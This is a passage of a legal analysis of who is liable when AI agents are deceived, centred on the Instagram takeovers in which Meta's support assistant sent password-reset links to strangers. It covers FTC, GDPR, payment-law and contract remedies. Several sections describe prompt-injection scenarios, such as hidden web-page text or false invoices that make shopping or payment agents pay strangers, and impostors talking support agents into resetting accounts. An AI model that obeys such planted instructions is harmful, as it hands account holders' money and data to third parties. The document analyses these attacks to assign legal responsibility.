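Section 5 of the FTC Act does not mention computers, but in the 2000s the FTC began to treat poor data security as unfair under it, mostly in cases that companies settled. The hotel group Wyndham challenged the FTC's case in court. According to the FTC, hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed passwords that were easy to guess and failed to use firewalls.

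In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if somebody else caused it more directly. The court rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. Wyndham also complained that the FTC had never published rules stating what security it required. The court thought the statute gave fair warning, because § 45(n) requires a company to weigh the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security.

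The FTC's unfairness test is close to the Hand formula in negligence. But the FTC does not have to establish a duty of care or get around the economic loss rule, and it can demand the company's records before it sues.

*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is a closer precedent for an AI agent. Neovi ran a website that created cheques for its users without adequately verifying that they controlled the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. Neovi said it had only supplied a tool, but the Ninth Circuit held that the company had itself caused the injury by creating and delivering the cheques. A deployer does something similar when its agent sends a stranger a working reset link.

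*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) limits what the FTC can order. File-sharing software on an employee's computer had exposed a file with details of about 9,300 patients of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that careless security could be unfair, but set the order aside because no judge could tell from its wording whether LabMD had obeyed. The court also said that unfairness must rest on a policy already found in the Constitution, statutes or the common law.

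Under *LabMD*, an FTC order requiring a deployer to make its agent reasonably resistant to persuasion would probably be too vague. The ruling therefore gives the FTC a reason to order limits on what agents can do instead. For example, an order to send reset links only to an address already on file would be specific enough.

### Whether the Instagram takeovers involved an unfair practice

The first part of the unfairness test looks easy to meet. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal Meta documents, that the attacks affected about 34,000 accounts. Hackers breached about 20,000 of them, close to the figure Meta gave Maine, and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Short usernames have resale value, so those owners lost something worth money.

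For the rest, the injury is less clear. Under the FTC's 1980 policy, emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and Meta says it does not know what the intruders viewed. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, because the FTC had alleged only a risk that hackers would exploit its products. The FTC is in a better position here because the Instagram hackers did get in, but it would still want victims who could describe what they lost.

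In *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better*, the blogger Dissent (2024) quotes a letter that a coalition of attorneys general sent to Meta about account takeovers on Facebook and Instagram. The attorneys general had received complaints of thieves charging thousands of dollars to stored credit cards, buying advertisements, and posing as friends in need of money. The letter makes such losses foreseeable, but it predates the 2026 hijackings and so cannot prove that those hijackers caused them.

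Meta's best defence is on the second part, because it says anyone who had turned on two-factor authentication was safe and so the injury was avoidable. But the injury must have been reasonably avoidable, and users had no reason to suspect the support tool. The FTC took a similar view of Ring, the doorbell camera company, in 2023. It accused Ring of being slow to protect customers against password attacks that had compromised about 55,000 accounts in the United States, even though those customers could have chosen stronger passwords. Ring settled, so no court ruled on the point.

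The third part depends on how the FTC describes the practice. If the practice is using AI to help people recover their accounts, the benefits are considerable. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Meta introduced the chatbot to address a longstanding lack of human support for people who lose access. Meta said, as Isaac and Tan reported, that its automated agents had raised the number of users recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in a year. The attorneys general had asked for better help for takeover victims and better prevention, so the tool partly answered their complaint.

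If the practice is described as sending reset links without comparing addresses, however, it has almost no benefit to weigh. Meta cannot easily claim one, because it says the system should have rejected those requests. This narrower description is fairer because Meta could have repaired the check without removing the assistant.

Meta could then object that an isolated bug is not a "practice." To respond, the FTC would need evidence of how Meta tested the tool before launch, whether anyone had tried an unfamiliar email address, and how the company handled early complaints. Based on the dates in the Maine filing, 44 days passed between the breach and its discovery. That is a long time for a fault to go undiscovered when outsiders could find it by making a request, but the delay alone does not prove that Meta's testing or monitoring was unreasonable.

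### Whether Meta's safety claims were deceptive

In the months before the takeovers, Meta told users that AI was making their accounts safer. Most of these claims appear in its December 2025 post, *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*. Others come from its March 2026 announcement and a product page that 404 Media quoted.

| Claim | What it described | Difficulty for the FTC |
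|---|---|---|
| New account hacks fell by more than 30% in a year (December) | Facebook and Instagram before the takeovers | It may be true |
| AI systems flag compromised accounts "before harm occurs" (December) | Account security generally | Users may not take it to mean every time |
| Systems recognise a user's usual device and locations "better than ever" (December) | Account recovery | "Better than ever" may be true of a weak system |
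| "Account security and recovery" (product page) | The support assistant | It names a function and promises no result |
| AI spotted a takeover from a new location and a changed password (March) | Early tests of content-enforcement systems | It concerned different software |

Meta's March claim was about systems for finding scams and illegal content, not the support assistant, and so was its statement that it was "rigorously testing" its AI. That makes the March claim harder to use against Meta, even though it describes almost exactly what happened on Instagram a few weeks later.

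The December claims about flagging compromised accounts and recognising devices are more useful to the FTC. Engadget reported the device claim alongside the takeovers. Meta made that claim while describing changes to account recovery, and a user could reasonably infer that a recovery request from an unfamiliar device would meet some resistance. In the same post, Meta wrote that its systems blocked suspicious logins, so that users could use their accounts "without worry". This is fairly close to a factual claim about how the protection works, rather than the kind of general boast a company may make.

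The FTC would still have to connect the claims to the tool that failed. Meta called that tool High Touch Support in its letter to Nebraska, while Isaac and Tan quote internal documents that refer to an experiment named "IG Forgot Password Chat". In March, Meta had said that password resets through the new assistant would reach Instagram "in the future". Its lawyers could argue that the public claims concerned other products. But the legal test is what a reasonable user would have understood, and users don't know the internal names. The FTC would also need Meta's records to determine whether device recognition was working in the recovery chat and whether the company had evidence for its claims when it made them.

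The FTC's case against Twitter is a precedent. In January 2009 a hacker guessed an administrative password at Twitter, reset users' passwords and took over several accounts, including Barack Obama's. The FTC brought a deception case because Twitter had promised to protect users' information but neglected ordinary precautions, such as strong administrative passwords. Twitter settled in 2010. The FTC did not have to prove what each account holder had lost, so deception is an attractive ground when a company cannot tell what the intruders saw.

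### The 2020 order against Facebook

Meta is not in the position of a company facing its first section 5 case. In 2019 Facebook, as the company was then called, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 FTC privacy order. The replacement order took effect in 2020, lasts 20 years and also covers Instagram and WhatsApp. Its main requirements are that the company must:

- not misrepresent how far it protects the privacy or security of users' information;
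- maintain a comprehensive information security programme;
- review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch, and document the review;
- submit to regular assessments by an independent outsider;
- report certain incidents affecting 500 or more users to the FTC within 30 days of discovery;
- have a committee of independent directors oversee privacy, and have the chief executive certify compliance.

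A deceptive claim about account security would violate both section 5 and the order's ban on misrepresentation. Violating the order carries a stronger sanction because the FTC could seek civil penalties.

The product review may matter more. If Meta followed the order, it should have assessed the recovery tool's risks in writing before launch. That assessment would show whether anyone considered that a stranger might supply his own email address. A thorough review would help Meta present the failure as an honest bug. If the review was missing or perfunctory, that could be a violation even if the FTC could not prove injury.

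The duty to report incidents is less certain to apply, because its definition of an incident seems aimed at outside parties, such as app developers, who misuse data in breach of Facebook's platform terms, whereas the hijackers were intruders. Meta might also invoke *LabMD* against the requirement for a "comprehensive" security programme, though Meta, unlike LabMD, agreed to that wording.

### What regulators have done

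By early December 2026, neither the FTC, nor any state attorney general, nor Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Meta's handling of Europeans' data, had announced an investigation or a case over the takeovers. Meta had said in June that it was notifying regulators.

State attorneys general have also pursued Meta over matters that do not concern the recovery tool. In August 2026, Meta settled with Maine and 50 other states and territories over claims that its platforms were addictive, especially to children. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* put the total at $17 billion, and McCauley's (2026) *Maine to receive $56 million in landmark Meta settlement over addictive features* put Maine's share at $56 million. In October, Rhode Island sued Meta over scam advertisements on its services, according to Horwitz and Paul (2026) in *Rhode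 Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*.

The silence does not clear Meta, because investigations are often confidential at first and the DPC took six years to decide a case about a 2018 Facebook breach. The National Association of Attorneys General's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call On Meta* (2024) shows that account takeovers were already a shared concern among the states. In their letter, the attorneys general called investment in prevention and response "mandatory", which would make it harder for Meta to say it had not been warned.

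A regulator would also look at what Meta did afterwards. Meta told Nebraska that it had disabled the tool and was reviewing similar recovery systems. The internal documents record a decision to pause one experiment and leave all other products on. Those statements are compatible if the fault was confined to the experiment, but the decision to leave the other products on would look much worse if any of them lacked the same check.

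### State consumer law and breach notices

Every state has a general consumer protection statute, and many resemble section 5. Attorneys general can enforce these laws without the FTC, and many states let consumers sue too. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state can seek up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted 1,000 hijacked accounts as separate violations, the maximum would be $2.5 million. But a private claimant must have lost money or property, and can generally recover only what the company took from her. An Instagram user who paid Meta nothing could recover little under this law, even if the hijacker cost her thousands of dollars.

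Every state also requires companies to tell residents about certain data breaches. These laws define personal information narrowly, typically as a name combined with a detail such as a Social Security number, driver's license number or financial account details. Some, including California's and Nebraska's, also cover a username or email address combined with a password that opens an online account.

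It isn't clear that the takeovers fit these definitions. The hijackers set new passwords without learning the old ones. In the Maine Attorney General's listing, the entry for information acquired in combination with a name is blank. Meta may have decided that notifying was safer than arguing over whether it had to, since the intruders could have found almost anything in people's messages.

Maine's law gives a company 30 days to notify residents once it knows of a breach and has identified its scope. Meta's notification date of 19 June met that deadline even if the 30 days are counted from the discovery of the breach. Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) says that Meta also reported the breach to California and Vermont. California requires a company to file with its attorney general only if it must notify more than 500 residents, so the number of residents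 affected there was probably much larger than in Maine or Nebraska.

Breach notification laws do not provide compensation, but the notices can help people who sue. Meta's letter gives the date of discovery, the type of data exposed and the company's explanation. A claimant could quote Meta's admission that the system "did not properly verify" the address, and the company would find it hard to give a court a different account.

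### California's private claim for data breaches

California goes further than most states by offering compensation without proof of loss. Under Civil Code § 1798.150, a resident can sue a business covered by the state's privacy act if its failure to maintain reasonable security led to the theft or disclosure of certain unencrypted data. In 2026 the court can award between $107 and $799 per person for each incident, or the actual loss if that is greater.

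Suppose a large recruitment firm's AI agent is persuaded to send a stranger the names and social security numbers of 5,000 Californian applicants. If the firm's security was unreasonable, it would owe between $535,000 and almost $4 million, even if nobody misused the numbers. If they sued for negligence instead, most of the applicants would struggle to show a loss that the law compensates.

The qualifying data are much the same as under the notification law. They include a name together with a social security number, an identity document number, medical information, or financial account details with any code needed to use the account. An email address also qualifies if combined with a password or security answer that gives access to the account. A date of birth, telephone number or private message does not qualify by itself.

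Most Instagram victims would therefore have difficulty under the statute, which protects the consumer's information from theft or disclosure. They could argue that the hijacker obtained an email address and a password that opened the account, but he created that password himself, so it would be a stretch to say that Meta disclosed it. An owner who had sent a friend a photograph of her passport would have a better claim, provided she could show that the intruder had obtained it and that Meta's security had been unreasonable.

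The claimant must also give the business 30 days' notice before seeking the fixed sums, because a business that actually cures the violation can avoid them. Improving security after a breach does not count as a cure, so repairing the faulty check is not enough. It is hard to see what would cure the release of a social security number. Claims in federal court must also meet the standing rules in *TransUnion*.

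### Consumer law in the United Kingdom

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way" as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A retailer therefore cannot answer the CMA by blaming its software contractor, even if it may later recover money from that contractor.

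Businesses should test an agent before using it, have people check its decisions regularly and correct problems quickly, especially if it deals with large numbers of customers. The CMA can act against a breach of consumer law without first going to court. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* puts the maximum fine at £300,000 or 10% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. The business may also have to compensate customers. These powers took effect in April 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

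The CMA used the comparison with an employee to explain how it will apply consumer law. Its guidance cannot create a new claim for damages, although the comparison sounds stronger than the position in negligence, where no company can be vicariously liable for software. The CMA's examples involve agents that mislead customers, overlook their cancellation rights or wrongly refuse refunds, but none involves an impostor. A customer whose account was hijacked could argue that the business had failed to treat her fairly, but the CMA has not said when a stranger's successful deception of an agent would breach consumer law.

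A customer who pays for a service has a more direct claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a trader to perform the service with reasonable care and skill and prevents the trader from excluding that duty in its terms. The claim avoids some of the obstacles in negligence, but the customer still has to prove the lack of care.

### Security and notification under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller will normally be the deployer. Under Article 32, it must use security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. These measures include regular testing where appropriate.

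Article 32 allows a company to use an agent that someone might deceive, provided the surrounding protection suits what the agent can do. An agent that only reports a shop's opening hours needs little protection, but one that can open every customer's messages needs protection that still works after the agent has been deceived. Because a conventional address check costs little, leaving it out would be hard to justify.

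Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Meta discovered the Instagram problem on 31 May, so a 72-hour deadline would have expired around 3 June, two days before it wrote to Nebraska. The number of Europeans affected is unknown. Claim Depot describes all 20,225 people as Americans, but the Maine listing does not.

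An AI support agent can make it harder to tell when a company became aware of a breach. According to 404 Media, people whose Instagram accounts had been stolen said they had no way to reach a human about the problem. If victims can complain only to software, their reports may sit unread for weeks. European regulators treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and they expect it to have a system for finding out. A company that set up a complaints channel nobody monitored might breach its security duties even if the 72-hour notification period had not begun.

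The DPC dealt with a similar failure at Facebook, where flaws in the code let strangers obtain digital keys to about 29 million accounts in 2018, including some 3 million in Europe. In December 2024 the DPC fined Meta €251 million, of which €240 million was for faults in the system's design and €11 million was for an incomplete notification and poor records of the breach. Arthur Cox's *Data Protection Enforcement in Ireland* lists the inquiry into the notification and records. The split suggests that the DPC would care more about how a company built an AI agent's system than about how it reported the failure.

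The DPC has since started checking whether organisations keep the breach records that Article 33(5) requires, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. It also considers multi-factor authentication a baseline security standard. Meta could cite that view against users who had not turned it on, but the GDPR places the duty of security on the controller. In September 2026 the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a review of its supervision of AI. The DPC expects more cases involving AI agents, according to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026).

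### Compensation and the burden of proof

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage because of a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress, from the controller. The controller escapes liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

The EU's Court of Justice explained how this works in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21), decided in December 2023, which followed a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority. Hackers had taken data on more than 6 million people and published it online. One of those people, known as VB, claimed about €510 in compensation because she feared that someone would misuse her data.

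The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires appropriate measures, not infallible ones. But the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, and a national court must examine them in detail. The controller is not excused because criminals carried out the attack. It has to show that no failure of its own contributed to the damage. VB's fear could count as damage if she proved it and it was well founded in the circumstances.

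| Issue | Negligence | Compensation under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the security | Claimant must prove carelessness | Controller must prove the measures were appropriate |
| Missing or inconclusive records | Usually hurt the claimant | Usually hurt the controller |
| A stranger's crime | May break the chain of causation | No defence by itself |
| Purely financial loss | Often not recoverable | Recoverable |
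| Distress short of psychiatric illness | Not enough in England | Enough if proved |
| Damage and its link to the breach | Claimant must prove both | Claimant must prove both |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. In the worked example on negligence, nobody could say whether the second identity check was worth the inconvenience to users. An American claimant would lose on that evidence, whereas a European court would ask the company to justify omitting the check. The company would probably fail if it had never measured the risk or tested the alternatives.

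Two later rulings apply the same approach to mistakes by staff, which resemble the deception of an agent more than hacking does. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (Case C-687/21), a shop's employees gave one customer's contract, with his income and bank details, to another man who had pushed in front of him. The employees recovered the papers within about half an hour. The court held that their mistake did not by itself prove poor security, and that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage. A single conversation in which an agent releases a record to an impostor would likewise prove little without evidence of how the deployer had set up the agent.

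In *juris* (Case C-741/21), a company kept sending a lawyer advertising after he had objected, and it blamed someone who had not followed its instructions. The court rejected this defence because a controller must make sure that people working under its authority follow its instructions. A deployer would probably fail too if it argued that its software had ignored a written instruction. The GDPR therefore requires more than writing sensible instructions, and a company is unlikely to reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

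The United Kingdom has kept Articles 32, 33 and 82 in its own GDPR. These European rulings all came after Brexit, so they do not bind UK courts, but the courts may take them into account. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), an administrator had posted police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that claimants did not have to meet a threshold of seriousness, though any fear of misuse had to be well founded. An English account holder whose negligence claim would fail under *Warren* may therefore still recover for distress.

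Compensation is usually small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on claims by Facebook users after strangers collected their data in bulk and published it. The court held that losing control of the data could itself be damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for someone who had suffered nothing more. If all 20,225 people in the Maine filing could claim at that rate, Meta would owe them about €2 million, less than 1% of the Irish fine for the 2018 breach.

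## Payments made after an agent is deceived

Someone who loses money through a deceived AI agent may not have to prove that anyone was careless, because payment law often requires banks to refund customers regardless of fault. The refund depends on who made the payment and what authority they had. Both are easy to establish for a stolen card but much harder for an AI agent.

### Unauthorized transfers under Regulation E

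Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), a 1978 US statute. It covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumers' accounts, but not credit cards, business accounts or most wire transfers. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiates it "without actual authority" and the customer receives no benefit from it.

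The customer may have to bear part of the loss, depending on how quickly she reports it. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide for merchants, sets out the limits on her share.

| When the customer reports | Most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or code was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
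| After those 60 days | No limit on later transfers that prompt notice would have prevented |

A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection, and her contract with the bank cannot take it away. If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorized.

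The main exception covers a person to whom the customer "furnished" her card, code or other means of access. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who lends her card to a relative who then overspends is fully liable for his transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

The CFPB does not apply this exception to customers whom a thief has tricked. If a caller posing as the bank obtains a customer's login, the customer has not furnished it, and the bank must treat the caller's transfers as unauthorized. The CFPB published this answer in its FAQs in June 2021, and its *Electronic Fund Transfers* page still directed companies to it in July 2026. The agency withdrew a separate proposal on newer payment methods in May 2025, according to NASCUS's *Summary*. The FAQs are not binding rules, but this answer rests on the official comment that access obtained "through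 fraud or robbery" is unauthorized.

### When the bank's agent lets a stranger in

Suppose a stranger persuades a bank's AI support agent to reset a customer's password, then logs in and sends himself $4,000 from her account. The transfer is unauthorized because he had no authority to make it and the customer did not give him access. If she reports it promptly, she loses at most $50. She may lose nothing, because the two lower limits on her liability apply when her own means of access is lost or stolen, and the stranger used a new password. She does not have to show how the bank set up its agent or what a second identity check would have cost.

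The customer should not be liable if the agent sends the money itself, though the analysis changes slightly. The bank could argue that its software's transfer was its own and therefore not "unauthorized", since Regulation E excludes transfers by the bank or its employee from that definition. But the CFPB's comment frees customers from liability for an employee's erroneous or fraudulent transfers, and that protection should extend to software doing the employee's job. The bank must separately correct any "incorrect" transfer.

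Payment law can also help when the deployer is not a bank. If a hijacker uses a credit card stored in a social media account, the owner can dispute the charges with the card issuer without having to show that the social media company was negligent, but this does not compensate her for the hijacker's access to her private messages.

### When the customer's shopping agent is tricked

Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent her debit card details and asks it to buy a printer. Hidden text on a web page makes the agent pay $900 to a stranger. Like the bank customer in the previous example, she did not want the payment and received nothing for it. But there are at least three ways to describe who initiated the payment.

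- The customer did, using a tool. This follows the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and it means the transfer was not initiated by someone else.
- The company that runs the agent did. Regulation E's definition of a "person", reproduced by Lexaris, includes organizations, so she may have furnished her card details to that company and be liable for the whole $900.
- The stranger did, through the agent. He had no authority and she furnished nothing to him, so the bank must refund her, less any amount she owes under the limits.

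The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), considers the question largely settled against the customer because she handed over her credentials. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes only that the limits on a customer's liability "may not apply", even though banks would benefit from Goodwin's reading.

Goodwin's reading is convincing when the agent simply makes a bad choice. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, which is similar to the case of the relative who overspends. But when a stranger dictates the payment, one of the CFPB's examples may be a better comparison. In that example, a customer gives her card details to a mobile wallet provider, and a thief then hacks her phone and pays himself from the wallet. The CFPB treats that payment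 as unauthorized even though she willingly gave the provider her details.

The bank would answer that the thief in that example took over the phone, while the shopping agent was doing its job when it chose a payee after reading a web page. On this view, the customer is like someone whom a fraudster persuades to send money herself. Regulation E generally gives that person no refund, because she initiated the transfer.

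As with the false invoices discussed under agency law, the customer's claim is stronger if hidden text replaced her instructions than if a convincing fake shop offered the printer she asked for. If the stranger extracts the card number and uses it himself, the payment is plainly unauthorized. But in November 2026 Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents, so banks have no official answer to follow.

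Evidence will be a problem for the bank too. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference. The bank has the burden of proof, but the company that runs the agent holds the record of the customer's instructions.

A customer has a better chance of recovering her money if the agent paid by credit card. Regulation Z limits her liability for unauthorized use of the card to $50, but use is authorized if the person using it had even apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), a company that had entrusted a fuel card to a pilot had to pay for fuel he bought outside the limits it had set, because lending him the card made him look authorized. A bank could make the same argument about a shopping agent. Regulation Z also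 lets a cardholder dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed. If the agent paid a fake shop for a printer, she can use that right without proving that the payment was unauthorized.

### Business accounts and the agreed security procedure

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Their transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every state has adopted in much the same form. Under § 4A-202, a business must bear the loss from an order it never authorized if three conditions are met:

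1. The bank and the business had agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders.
2. The procedure was "commercially reasonable", which a judge decides.
3. The bank proves that it followed the procedure, and any written instructions from the customer, in good faith.

To decide whether a security procedure is reasonable, the judge considers the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, any alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. If the customer refused a reasonable procedure and chose a weaker one, the weaker one also counts as reasonable, provided the customer agreed in writing to be bound by payment orders that passed it.

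In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that a bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. In May 2009, thieves had used a Maine construction company's login and security answers to send six payments totalling $588,851, of which about $345,000 was never recovered. The bank's software scored the payments as far riskier than the company's usual ones, but nobody at the bank reviewed the scores or called the company. The bank had also lowered the threshold for its security questions from $100,000 to $1, so customers typed the answers with almost every payment, giving malicious software more chances to record them.

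In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a thief used the login of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, to send $440,000 to Cyprus. The bank had offered "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Choice Escrow had declined it twice in writing, partly because it often had only one suitable employee in the office. The Eighth Circuit held that dual control would have been reasonable for the company, so Choice Escrow had to bear the loss.

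Patco and Choice Escrow both lost money to someone who used valid credentials. Patco's bank had ignored warnings from its own security system. Choice Escrow had rejected dual control, which requires two approvals for each payment and was the safeguard most likely to stop the theft. A business that asks its bank to let an AI agent pay invoices without human approval could put itself in Choice Escrow's position. Even dual control would do little to protect the business if the same agent gave both approvals.

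Under § 4A-203, the business can still recover if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with its payments nor from someone who got access or information through a source the business controlled. It makes no difference whether the business was at fault.

Suppose a building firm and its bank have agreed that each payment order needs a password and a code sent to the finance manager's phone. A stranger persuades the bank's AI agent to reset the password and register his own phone, then orders a transfer of $150,000. The firm did not authorize the order, so the bank must rely on the security procedure to charge the firm for it. If the agreement required a call to the firm before anyone changed the phone, the bank broke the procedure and owes the firm $150,000 plus interest. If it required no call, the firm can argue that the procedure was unreasonable because a stranger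 could redirect the code just by asking. Even if the judge disagrees, the firm should recover under § 4A-203, because the stranger obtained everything he needed from the bank.

The result is probably reversed, and the firm loses the $150,000, if its own AI agent reads a false invoice containing hidden instructions and orders the same transfer with valid credentials. The bank has followed the procedure, and the stranger has used a system the firm controls. The firm might argue that he never "obtained access" to its system because he only sent an invoice. But the firm must prove that he did not obtain access, and it would be asking the court to ignore how he caused the payment.

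### Refunds in the United Kingdom

The UK protects consumers in both situations, under separate rules. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone stole or misused her card or login, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details. The bank must prove that she consented, and a record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough.

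If a fraudster tricks a customer into making a payment herself, she has authorized it, and under *Philipp v Barclays Bank* the bank must normally carry it out. But since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent unless she was vulnerable. The scheme covers bank transfers within the UK, not card payments or transfers abroad such as Philipp's.

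A customer whose AI agent pays £20,000 on a false invoice might not be covered by either set of rules. The bank might argue that she consented to the payment because the order came through the procedure she had agreed to. It might also argue that the reimbursement scheme for tricked customers does not apply because the fraudster deceived software, not a consumer. The reimbursement rules have no clear equivalent of the Fraud Act's provision on statements made to machines. If both arguments succeeded, she would be worse off than a customer whose password was stolen or one who believed the invoice herself. A court could avoid this result by holding that her consent did not extend to a payment made on a stranger's instructions instead of hers.

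In its July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no government response by 16 November.

### Card-network rules and proposals for AI agents

Card networks have moved faster than legislatures. FBT Gibbons found that by April 2026 Visa's public rules expressly covered AI agents, while Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention them. According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition of Visa's rules requires an agent's provider to verify the cardholder's identity, obtain her consent, use only criteria she has set and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days.

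Visa also makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*. Read literally, this rule would make her pay for a purchase that a manipulator dictated. But a network rule cannot reduce her rights under EFTA, so her bank must still refund the payment if a court decides it was unauthorized. The rule could matter more to protections beyond the statute, such as the card networks' voluntary promise of zero liability for unauthorized transactions.

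Technical controls may prevent some of these disputes. FBT Gibbons describes a system from Stripe and OpenAI that limits a payment credential to one merchant and one basket total, and one from Google that records the customer's instructions with a cryptographic signature. A signed limit of $300 would be good evidence that the customer did not authorize a $900 payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, has users approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. This should stop many unwanted payments, but a user who approves a payment to a convincing fake shop will struggle to show that someone else initiated it.

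The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026 would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every purchase, only some or none. Chargeflow reports that consumers would keep their rights even if they let the agent buy without confirmation. The proposal does not cover financial services, so it would not settle when a bank must refund a payment.

In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has asked the CFPB to amend Regulation E so that customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. The Consumer Bankers Association does not expect the law to change soon and suggests that the industry write private rules covering developers, merchants and banks.

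Private rules would protect customers only on the payment systems that adopt them. Some agents can already pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, through the x402 system. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 settles payments instantly and gives customers no right to reverse them. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will choose such systems, and customers may not realise that they have lost their usual protection until they ask for a refund.

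## Dividing the loss among deployer, model developer, contractor and insurer

A deployer that has to compensate an account holder will try to recover the money from whoever else was at fault. How much it recovers depends largely on contracts the businesses signed beforehand. But the deployer's contract with the account holder may leave most of the loss with her.

### What a platform promises its users

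Sara Isgur's *Class Action Complaint* (2024) quotes the terms that Facebook users accept. Meta promises to "work hard" to maintain the security of its products, including their availability and confidentiality. But it caps its total liability to each user at $100 or the amount the user has paid Meta in the past 12 months, whichever is greater. The terms also rule out compensation for lost data and consequential losses (knock-on losses such as missed income), even if Meta was negligent.

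*Isgur v. Meta* is a proposed class action, on behalf of users with similar complaints, over hacks that happened before Meta introduced its AI assistant. Isgur says that in June 2023 hackers took over her Facebook account within minutes. She could not use Meta's automated recovery process because the hackers had changed the account's email address and phone number. She reported the theft through her partner's account and wrote to Meta's headquarters, but says she got no reply, while the hackers tried to defraud her friends and family.

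A promise to work hard is difficult to enforce, because a company can work hard and still let a hacker in. Judge William Orrick dismissed all the claims in January 2026 because the users had not identified a promise that Meta had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). He allowed them to amend their complaint.

Orrick also wrote that the terms did not "definitively preclude" any of the claims, as quoted in MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026). Daily Journal's *Meta can't rely on terms of service to bar hacked account lawsuit* (2026) described this as rejecting Meta's argument that the terms limit its liability. The quoted words are narrower, because a claim can go ahead and still be worth no more than $100. Isgur's original complaint sought damages within that limit.

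The amended complaint relies on a more specific part of the terms, the licence users give Meta to use what they post. The plaintiffs argue that users can end this licence by deleting their posts, but that someone who is locked out cannot delete anything, so Meta goes on profiting from her content. Meta answered that its terms guarantee neither access to an account nor an unconditional right to delete data, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026). In June, Meta added that deleting content does not end the licence, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026).

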